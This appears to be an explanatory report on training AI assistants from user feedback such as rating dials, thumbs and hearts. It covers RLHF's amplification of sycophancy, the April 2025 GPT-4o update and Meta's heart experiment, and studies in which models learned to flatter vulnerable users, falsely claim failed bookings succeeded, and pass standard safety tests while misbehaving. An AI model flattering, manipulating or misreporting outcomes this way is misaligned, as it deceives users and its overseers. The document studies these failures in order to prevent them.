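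The median can also hide harm. If 60 users mildly like an explanation and give it +0.1, while 40 are badly confused and give it −0.9, the mean is −0.3 but the median is +0.1. A median could have hidden the smokers' disapproval of Baggaley's anti-smoking film, because smokers were just under half of the viewers. A developer should therefore check the ratings of important groups separately before using a median to protect against dishonest ratings.

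None of these methods can show whether a popular claim is true, so the developer should check facts such as the café's rent against evidence.

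## What does an assistant learn when it is rewarded for moving the dial?

Training on a dial will make some of an assistant's habits more common, and not all of them will be useful, even if every user rates honestly. Political consultants have long shaped speeches similarly, testing lines on a panel and keeping the ones that score well. Mathematically, a slight preference for flattery among users can produce an assistant that flatters most of the time. Assistants trained on thumb and heart ratings have already picked up such habits.

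### Speakers who test their lines

Frank Luntz, an American pollster who has worked mainly for Republicans, told PBS's *The Persuaders* in 2003 that dials show "every single word, every single phrase" that works. He had just used a panel to test arguments for a power company and planned to give the company the winning wording. He said the language, not the substance, had won the panel over.

*Word Games*, an article by the dial manufacturer Dialsmith, describes a similar case. When a client tested a message about international trade, the readings plunged at the claim that "protectionism is bad". Most of the panel didn't know what protectionism was, but thought it sounded like something good. The consultants replaced the word before the second round. This was a sensible use of a dial because it revealed that people had misunderstood the message.

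It is harder to show that testing changes what politicians say in office. *The invention of 'quantifiably safe Rhetoric'*, an essay on Ronald Reagan's pollster Richard Wirthlin, argues that presidents since at least Reagan have used opinion research to find safe things to say. The best statistical evidence comes from *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019), which analysed speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016 and estimated how often an observer could guess a speaker's party from one minute of speech. The figure was 54% in 1873–75 and only 57% in 1989–90, but it reached 73% by 2007–09. Most of the increase came from the parties using different words for the same topics, such as "death tax" and "estate tax".

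The sharp rise began around the 1994 election, when the Republicans campaigned on the Contract with America, a platform whose wording Luntz had tested. Phrases from the Contract became much more common in Congress in 1995–96 and kept becoming more partisan even as politicians used them less.

Gentzkow and colleagues think new methods of persuasion were a likely cause, but they can't rule out others, such as the growth of cable television. The Contract also listed what Republicans would do once they controlled Congress, so its phrases would probably have come up in 1995 anyway. Because Luntz also used polls and ordinary focus groups, nobody knows how much the dials contributed. The evidence falls far short of supporting the company's marketing claim, quoted by Mitchell, that its use of dials "guarantees perfection".

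Luntz also told PBS that almost anything was acceptable except lying. A consultant can throw away a false line that scored well, but training has no step for removing such lines unless the developer adds one.

### How training spreads a trait

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens to an assistant that is rewarded for answers people like. If training works perfectly, the probability of each answer $y$ to a question $x$ becomes

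$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $r$ is the reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ is the strength of the training. In the earlier formula for RLHF, $\beta$ was the strength of the brake, so a large value there corresponds to a small value here.

Now take any trait that an answer can have, and let $g(y)$ be 1 if the answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. Differentiating the average of $g$ gives

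$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(g,r)$$

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait receive more reward on average than answers without it. The trait then becomes more common as training gets stronger, even if it only tends to occur alongside whatever causes the higher reward.

Suppose half of an assistant's answers flatter the user, and flattering answers earn 0.2 more than candid ones. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the share of flattering answers at first rises by about five percentage points for each unit of $\beta$. In full, the share is

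$$\frac{e^{0.2\beta}}{1+e^{0.2\beta}}$$

which is 55% at $\beta=1$, 73% at $\beta=5$ and 88% at $\beta=10$.

In the formula developers use to fit reward models to people's choices, a reward gap of 0.2 means raters pick the flattering answer only 55% of the time. Raters who are almost indifferent to flattery can therefore produce an assistant that flatters in 88% of its answers.

The effect also depends on how common the trait is before training. If only 1% of answers are flattering, the same training raises the share to 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is small when the original model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, although flattery still becomes seven times as common in this example.

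For stronger training, the researchers prove an exact version of the result:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g]-\mathbb{E}_0[g]=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(g,e^{\beta r}\big)$$

The subscript 0 means we calculate the average and covariance for the model before training. Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Say candid answers always earn 0.1, while 95% of flattering answers earn 0 and the other 5% earn 1. Flattery earns less on average, and its share falls slightly below 50% at $\beta=1$, but at $\beta=10$ it is over 99%. A developer who ran a short trial would see flattery decline and might wrongly conclude that longer training was safe.

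### Where the reward for agreement comes from

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. To find out when raters' choices will lead to it, they compare answers that agree with the belief and answers that correct it. If $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair, their measure of bias is the average log-odds:

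$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, agreement earns a higher average reward whenever $B$ is positive. An imperfect reward model will still favour agreement if the bias is large enough compared with its errors. The reward gap is at least

$$B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the predicted probabilities, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the second term is 0.11, so a bias of 0.2 would survive.

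However, $B$ can be negative even when a majority of raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be outrageous, $B$ is about −0.21 and the reward favours correction.

The researchers then tested existing reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The answers that agreed earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

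When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on these questions and decreased it on the others. This matches the theory's prediction, though any other result would have been surprising because the answers were picked by their reward.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how agreeable the answers were in three large collections of human ratings, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

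| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which counts against the idea that raters simply like flattery. But training can amplify a weak preference. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose it about 59% of the time, compared with 55% in the earlier example. A model could also learn from cases where agreement is appropriate that agreement is good in general.

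Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, as a dial's users would be. Of the three collections, theirs showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that training makes an assistant more sycophantic when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because the same misconceptions then affect both the question and the rating. But the three collections differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't test the conjecture.

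### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

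OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, and the GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

We can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time.

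The reasons OpenAI missed the problem are clearer. Its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

Such trials measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how much people use the model. OpenAI was therefore checking the update partly with the same signal it had trained on, so a model that had learned to please people would likely pass. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy and block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the trial data look good.

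### Hearts and farewells at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions gives a cleaner comparison, because Han and colleagues trained three models that differed only in how much weight hearts had in the reward. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and penalized for moving too far from the starting model. The researchers then randomly assigned real users to the three models, with at least a million prompts for each.

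| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The most heavily trained model learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish, it could say goodbye in every reply. This is an example of the covariance result, since farewells tend to appear in messages that people like but don't make an answer better. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

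Some of the change was good. Replies became more cheerful without getting longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone may be much of what people want. But hearts are so rare that the 28% increase means only about 28 more per 100,000 messages, while the helpfulness score fell 16%.

Beforehand, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users left hearts, measured across ten earlier versions of the assistant. Those versions hadn't been trained to earn hearts, so nobody could tell from this high correlation what would happen once a model was.

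### Learning which users to flatter

The examples so far have treated users as one group. But in the formula, training reweights the answers to each prompt $x$ separately, and a prompt can include everything the user has said about themselves.

Suppose flattery earns 0.2 less reward than candour with 98% of users but 1 more with the remaining 2%. If half of all answers flatter at the start, at $\beta=10$ the trained assistant flatters the majority only 12% of the time and the minority almost always. Overall, flattery falls from 50% to 14%, so a developer who looked only at the average would think training had made the assistant more honest.

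Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs ratings from users played by another language model. In one setting, users discussed temptations such as drugs or theft in therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of these users gave good ratings for encouragement, the model learned to encourage that 2% and give the others appropriate advice.

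The descriptions of the 2% used in training included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant, but the researchers report that the model learned to target them even without these hints.

The model also learned to deceive people who weren't especially vulnerable. In another setting, it tried to book tickets for users, but the booking system returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the booking had failed, so it learned to claim that it had succeeded.

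Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed these changes. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model's scores were no different from those before training.

The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers had designed them to, so the experiments can't show how many real people would. Williams and colleagues reply that the problem would arise even if very few people did. That seems right if the model can recognize those people, although the study doesn't show how easily it could do so in real conversations.

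### What a dial would add

A thumbs rating spreads the penalty for one unwelcome sentence over the whole answer. Suppose the café answer has ten sentences of equal length, the rent warning gets a reading of −0.4, and a pleasant sentence in its place would get +0.2. Replacing the warning would raise the average for the whole answer by only 0.06, but if the developer rewards each sentence separately, the gain is 0.6. At $\beta=10$, an assistant that starts by replacing the warning half of the time would end up doing so 65% of the time with the whole-answer reward and over 99% of the time with the sentence-level reward. The developer could train less strongly to limit this, but that would also slow down useful changes, such as explaining terms more clearly.

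A second risk arises if the assistant can see the dial during the conversation. It could start to mention the rent, notice the reading drop and go back to praising the plan. The model in Williams and colleagues' simulation had to work out from indirect clues who likes flattery, but the dial would show this within seconds. OpenAI may have had a similar setup in mind in 2025, when its first statement about GPT-4o promised that users could give real-time feedback to "directly influence their interactions". An assistant could also use the readings well, for example by slowing down for a user who is lost, if it could tell confusion from dislike.

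Past readings could have a similar effect if the assistant remembers them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user just before that user's question. Without any further training, this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, while another person's profile made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A record of what makes a user turn the dial up or down would be a much more detailed guide to pleasing them than one paragraph, although nobody seems to have tested one.

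Just as Meta's model learned that farewells attract hearts, an assistant trained on a dial could also learn to ask for approval, with questions like "Does that sound good?", if doing so raises the readings. Since a dial stays where the user leaves it, one successful early request could raise every reading until the user next moves it.

A developer can avoid the second risk fairly easily by hiding the readings from the assistant and using them only for later training. To avoid the others, the developer has to change the reward or the training itself.

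### Mixing in other rewards

The most common safeguard is to combine users' approval with other rewards. In the earlier example, adding an accuracy reward that is 0.1 higher for candid answers than for flattering ones halves the gap in favour of flattery. At $\beta=10$, the share of flattering answers then reaches 73% instead of 88%. To stop the increase completely, the accuracy reward would have to favour candour by at least 0.2.

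Mixing in other rewards therefore helps only if they discourage the bad habit strongly enough. At Meta, a weight of 0.1 on hearts produced no obvious reward hacking, though "bye" still became almost three times as common. At OpenAI, the main reward was apparently strong enough until the update changed the balance. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that would count hearts only when an answer already has a high helpfulness score, but they haven't tested it.

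Williams and colleagues added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But the models scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer might think the problem was solved.

They also had a stronger language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. An assistant could likewise keep the rent warning to pass a filter, but phrase it so gently that the user ignores it.

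Shapira and colleagues suggest that written rules or AI judges could replace human ratings and avoid raters' biases. But AI judges can be biased in the same way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions based on values such as empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided correcting the user, even when the user was wrong.

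The researchers trained a small model with each of 20 such sets of instructions, and again with instructions that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind and 36.9% with the second, a gap of 3 points, up from 0.3 at step 10. They had chosen values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

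### Limiting drift and penalizing agreement

Developers can also keep the trained model close to the original. In the flattery example, this means choosing a small $\beta$. At $\beta=1$, flattery reaches only 55%. But any useful trait that earns 0.2 more and starts at 50% also reaches only 55%, because the limit restricts good and bad changes alike. Meta's models had such a limit, and the most heavily trained one still learned to overuse farewells.

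A penalty aimed at agreement is more selective. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest one that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a given question:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the original model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the flattery example, the penalty is exactly 0.2, the size of the reward gap. The model trained with this penalty is closer to what ordinary training would have produced than any other model that is no more sycophantic than the original, so it should keep most of the other improvements.

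Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. Papadatos and Freedman found less sycophancy when they used this adjusted reward to select the best of several answers. The method needs software that can detect agreement, including subtle agreement through selective framing, and the model may learn whatever forms the software misses. The method also doesn't change the sycophancy already present in the original model.

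The penalty applies only when the user's belief is false, so someone has to decide which beliefs are false. The café user's optimism is probably unwise, but it isn't a factual error like a wrong date. Penalizing all agreement instead would discourage the assistant from telling people they are right when they are.

One objection is that researchers use the word "sycophancy" too loosely. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways of measuring it, such as asking a model "Are you sure?" or telling the model about the user's background. None of the studies it reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. The paper recommends more neutral terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for tests that don't measure this perception.

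People who notice sycophancy disagree about whether it is bad. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines discussions in a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users there resented constant praise, and some had exposed it by proposing ideas they knew were bad. But others who were isolated or dealing with trauma wanted affirmation, and Noshin and colleagues argue that removing it entirely may be a mistake. People who post in such a forum aren't typical users, and the comfort they describe doesn't show that affirmation helped them in the long run.

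The objection is a good reason not to compare percentages from studies with different definitions, and it makes a general penalty hard to design. It doesn't affect the covariance result, which holds for any trait a developer can count. The developer of the café assistant could count the answers that include the rent and the break-even date, and check whether that number falls as the dial readings rise.

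## What other feedback can an assistant learn from, and what would a dial add?

People already react to assistants without a dial by replying, correcting drafts, buying things or leaving. These reactions take no extra effort, and a reply often gives the reason for a reaction, which a dial reading can't do. A dial's main advantage is that it can show roughly which part of a long answer caused a reaction, even if the user never mentions it. This could help a developer find moments worth asking users about, whether or not the readings make a good reward.

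| Feedback | Cost to the user | What it shows about the cause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb or heart | One press | Only which answer it was | Few users leave one |
| Dial | Constant attention | Roughly which sentence, but not why | Confusion, dislike and slips look alike |
| Next message | Nothing extra | Often the reason, in words | Many replies contain no verdict, or are only polite |
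| Edits to a draft | Nothing extra | Exactly what the user changed | The user's version may be wrong |
| Purchase or other action | Nothing extra | Whether the user acted, but not why | Rare, late and not always in the user's interest |
| Face, voice or brain signals | Little effort, but a loss of privacy | Roughly when | Software often misreads them |

### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, describe a way to train a model directly on users' replies. Suppose the assistant says that a new café may need a year to break even, and the user replies, "What does break even mean?" The method then works like this:

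1. The developer gives the model the original question again, together with the user's reply and a note that this is a future message that should guide the answer.
2. The model doesn't write a new answer. It goes through its old one and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token if it had known about the reply.
3. The developer compares these probabilities with the original ones.
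4. Training makes tokens more likely if the reply raised their probability, and less likely if the reply lowered it.

The signal for the token in position $i$ is

$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model originally gave that token, and $q_i$ is the probability it gives the token after reading the reply. Both depend on the conversation so far and on the part of the answer before the token. If the model originally gave "break" a probability of 0.30, and the reply lowers this to 0.06, the signal is log(0.06/0.30), or about −1.6. If the probability of "rent" rises from 0.40 to 0.50, its signal is about +0.2. The model would learn to avoid the unexplained term but keep the information about rent. There is also no reaction lag to correct, because the reply itself makes clear which words the user means.

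"Hindsight" here means only that the model has read the reply. Unlike the users who give hindsight ratings, it has no information about how the café turned out.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice, each time on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations. One run used conversations that other researchers had selected for containing signs of feedback, and the other used a random sample. The table gives scores on standard tests.

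| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answers | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the users had been talking to older models, so this model was learning from reactions to answers it hadn't written. Selecting conversations clearly helped, but only about 3% of the original collection passed, so useful replies seem uncommon. When a user's reply had nothing to do with the answer, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the signal was close to zero and the model learned almost nothing.

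The method can also teach a model to please the user. If the café user replies, "Stop being so negative and help me pick a name", the rent figures become less likely in hindsight, and training will discourage them. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes whatever reward the user has in mind. None of the five tests in the table measures sycophancy.

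A model can adapt to one person quickly. After only 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, a smaller model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. A model might learn to flatter a user who likes flattery just as quickly. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

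### Separating the parts of a reply

One reply can contain several kinds of feedback. The café user might write, "The rent is half that. Could you explain it with a bakery as the example? Also, write me a birthday poem." The assistant should learn something different from each sentence.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a model split each reply into separate points and sort them by their relation to the original request:

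- A "Fix" is something every valid answer needed, such as the correct rent.
- A "Spec" is a preference that some valid answers meet and others don't, such as the bakery example.
- A "Null" point gives no reliable guidance about the original answer, such as the request for a poem.

Fixes change the model's default behaviour through a version of the hindsight comparison. Specs train a separate component that reads each finished answer and determines whether that particular request calls for a refinement. In tests, this component changed fewer than 20% of answers. Null points provide no training signal.

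With simulated feedback, this sorting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 on a test of learning from users. The plain hindsight comparison raised it to only 49.6. Sorting also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 49.8 to 53.2. That score reached only 51.3 if each reply had to go into a single category, and 50.7 if the model sorted the points without seeing the original request.

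Real users gave much less useful feedback than simulated users. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the user's first reply in each task was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users' replies met all three conditions in 97% of tasks, and real users' replies did in about 50%. Studies with simulated users may therefore overstate what a developer could learn from ordinary conversations.

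A dial reading of −0.3 can't be split in this way. The user may have turned the dial down because the assistant got the rent wrong, because they wanted another example, or because they didn't like the news. Only the mistake about the rent should change what the assistant tells everyone.

### Polite thanks and hidden failures

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a small model (0.6 billion parameters) keeps learning from reactions for weeks. The model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge accepted as successes. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, it averaged 55 after one week and 27 after two.

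Kongsilp then used a second model to judge each attempt from the simulated user's reaction. An early version of this judge treated politeness as success. In one case the assistant had bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this reaction the top score. In three of the five runs, the assistant trained on one to three such reactions on the first night and learned not to buy anything. Scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

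A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 from training on true outcomes. However, clear verdicts were so rare that the model got only about two lessons a day instead of 20. By day 60 those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, and Kongsilp doesn't know why they fell, since their lessons were still mostly correct.

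Even reading the reaction accurately didn't help when users couldn't see the result. In a customer-service test, the simulated customer had no access to the database in which the agent was supposed to change bookings and orders. Customers often sincerely thanked the agent after it had failed, and 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. After training on the judge's verdicts, a model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so the misleading thanks may explain only part of the fall. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could also be chance.

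These were tiny models and simulated users, and in the shop the model mostly learned to complete a purchase. A larger model with a broader job might be harder to damage with a few bad lessons. But the problem with hidden failures doesn't depend on the size of the model, and a dial wouldn't solve it. A customer who wanted to cancel their flight booking and wrongly believes the airline has done so will turn the dial up. The café user knows whether they understood the rent figure, but may not know whether it was right.

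### Corrections, purchases and other behaviour

Users sometimes fix a bad answer themselves. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on such corrections. Their software records the code before and after the programmer's cursor, waits until the programmer has finished working in that gap, and treats the code now there as the answer the model should have given. Another language model trims this to the piece the programmer needed at the time, and further checks remove faulty code.

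The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The researchers kept improving their data preparation during this time, so the rise had more than one cause. Among users outside the company, the rate was 25.0% with the old model and 37.6% with the new one.

Corrections are informative because the programmer has to use the resulting code. Still, Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a temporary workaround, and a model that learns from it will repeat the shortcut. The café user's edits would be similarly ambiguous. If the assistant drafts a business plan and the user changes the monthly rent, the edit shows exactly what they thought was wrong. But the user might also delete the paragraph on risks before sending the plan to a bank, and the data would look much the same even though the paragraph may have been correct.

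Other behaviour shows whether people acted on an answer. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used customers' purchases and their follow-up messages to an assistant on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. They first rewarded the model for placing the product the customer eventually bought near the top of its recommendations. They then trained it on customers' replies with a version of the hindsight comparison.

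| Training | Bought product ranked first | Revised answer fixed the customer's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 54% |
| Purchases only | 41% | 57% |
| Replies only | 28% | 60% |
| Purchases, then replies | 42% | 60% |

Learning from purchases mostly improved the assistant's choice of products, while learning from replies mostly improved its answers. In about two thirds of the useful replies, the customer stated a requirement that the assistant could have inferred. About a quarter rejected the recommendation without saying what was wrong, so they were no more specific than a fall in a dial reading.

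All of these tests used logged conversations, and a language model judged whether the revised answers fixed the complaints, so they don't show whether live customers would have been happier with what they bought. A purchase doesn't prove that the customer benefited, either. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the assistant misled people into buying products that lacked the feature they needed.

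User behaviour is also hard to compare between assistants because people bring harder requests to a better one. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which the developer counts an email draft as a success if the user copies it. Both models succeed with 90% of routine emails, but the better model succeeds with 70% of difficult ones and the other with 30%. The better model writes such good routine emails that most of its users try a difficult one next. Its success rate on second requests is 72%, compared with 83% for the worse model, whose users mostly stick to routine emails. Li points out that a model could raise its score by steering users towards easy requests. A dial would have the same problem, since a user who trusts the assistant enough to ask about their savings is more likely to hear something unwelcome.

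### Faces, voices and brain signals

Software could also infer approval from a user's face or voice, which would avoid the effort of turning a dial, but the inference is often wrong. In Mariooryad and Busso's tests, software that used the speaker's face to sort speech into two levels of valence (how positive or negative the emotion is) was right at most 72% of the time. Suppose a user dislikes ten of 100 sentences, and the software is right 72% of the time about both liked and disliked sentences. It will flag about seven of the ten disliked sentences as disliked, but also about 25 of the other 90, so more than three quarters of its flags will be false.

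Brain signals are faster than a dial. Poole and Lee describe error-related potentials, changes in the brain's electrical activity that begin within about a third of a second after a person notices a mistake. Electrodes on the scalp can record them, but other activity and noise partly hide them. The clear example in their review averages 185 trials, while an assistant's user hears each sentence once. The signal also reflects what the listener thinks is a mistake, so a true but surprising rent figure might trigger it.

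A dial is also more private, because it records only what the user chooses to report. A camera, microphone or headset can record reactions that the user would rather keep private, and a camera or microphone may also record other people in the room.

### Using a trace to find the right question

In Columbia University Libraries' oral history *Frank Stanton* (2006), Stanton recalls that in early radio research, the total of likes and dislikes was a crude measure. The main findings were the points in the trace where listeners switched between the two, because these showed writers and producers where to look.

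Researchers then asked listeners why they had reacted as they did. For one programme, Hallonquist and Suchman (in Lazarsfeld and Stanton) used each listener's interview to reconstruct the expected trace, and the resulting curve had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the original. This suggests that listeners could still explain their reactions afterwards, though they may have been trying to stay consistent with the tape in front of them.

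Current researchers do much the same. Lawson and colleagues describe finding the peaks and troughs in a trace, then asking about those moments in a focus group or with written questions. In one study they cite, many viewers trusted an older man in a farming video because he reminded them of their grandfather, a reason the trace alone could not have revealed.

The nearest example outside media research comes from classrooms. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025) is a manual for an app that alerts an interviewer when software detects a particular behaviour or emotion in a student. The alert is meant to let the interviewer ask about the moment before the student's memory of it changes. *What do you say?* (2025) describes a pilot in which signs of high or low engagement in a learning game triggered the interviews. These often lasted three to five minutes, and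 students usually kept playing while they talked. But the human interviewers returned to the same students many times and worked to earn their trust, which an automatic question can't easily do.

### The same procedure for an assistant

This is a proposal, since nobody seems to have tried it with an assistant and a dial. The café user listens to the whole answer while separate software records the dial readings and hides them from the assistant.

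1. The software looks for the sharpest fall in the trace, here from +0.4 to −0.3 when the warning begins.
2. It goes back about three seconds to allow for reaction lag, and picks out the nearest sentence and its neighbours.
3. After the answer ends, it repeats that passage and asks one neutral question, such as "Your rating changed around here. What were you thinking?"
4. The developer uses the reply to decide what the assistant should learn, if anything. The dial reading itself never becomes a reward.

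The first step needs some care. Lawson and colleagues mention a common rule that counts a reading as a trough if it is more than two standard deviations below the trace's average. The café trace has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so the warning's −0.3 is only 1.4 standard deviations below average and the rule would miss it. If a trace has just two levels, and a share $p$ of its readings are at the lower one, those readings lie

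$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations below the average. This exceeds two only if the dip takes up less than a fifth of the answer, or 12 seconds out of 60. For short answers, it is better to look for a large change between neighbouring passages.

The software should also detect a fall to neutral. Hallonquist and Suchman found that listeners who liked a programme overall tended to show dislike by letting go of the green button rather than pressing the red one. If a user usually keeps the dial at +0.6, a drop to 0 may be a complaint.

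The question comes after the answer because an interruption at second 25 would stop the user from hearing the rest of the argument. The wait is only about half a minute, so they should still remember the moment. The same fall in the trace could lead to very different training data:

| The user's reply | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| "I don't know what breaking even means" | Trains the assistant to explain the term |
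| "The rent is half that" | Checks the figure, then corrects it if the user is right |
| "You sounded as if I hadn't thought about this" | Tests a less condescending version of the warning |
| "I just didn't want to hear it" | Keeps the warning |
| "I bumped the dial" | Discards the reading |

For the first three replies, the developer could use the hindsight comparison or write a better answer by hand. Because the dial reading is not used as a reward, a fall in approval for the fourth reason no longer teaches the assistant to avoid bad news.

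Some bias could still get through. Suppose 1,000 users turn the dial down during a warning, 600 of them only because they dislike the news. If software sorts the replies and mistakes 1% of those 600 for complaints about a fault, six replies will wrongly train the assistant to soften its warnings. At 15.8%, the error rate of Kongsilp's earlier judge on a different task, the number would be about 95. People may also not know why they reacted, or may give a more respectable reason than the real one.

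The procedure also misses faults that users enjoy, such as flattery, because they don't make the dial fall and so never prompt a question. The developer should also ask about some randomly chosen sentences, and check facts separately, since a user who believes a false claim won't report it.

Random questions would also show whether the dial is worth the effort. If 500 of 1,000 questions asked after a sharp fall in the dial rating uncover a fault that the developer can fix, but only 100 of 1,000 random ones do, using the dial to time questions finds fixable faults five times as often. If the two numbers are about equal, the developer can drop the dial and ask questions at random. A third group of users should answer random questions without using a dial, because turning it may itself make people miss things and become confused.

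The number of sharp falls shouldn't become a target, however. An assistant could reduce it to almost nothing by never mentioning the rent.
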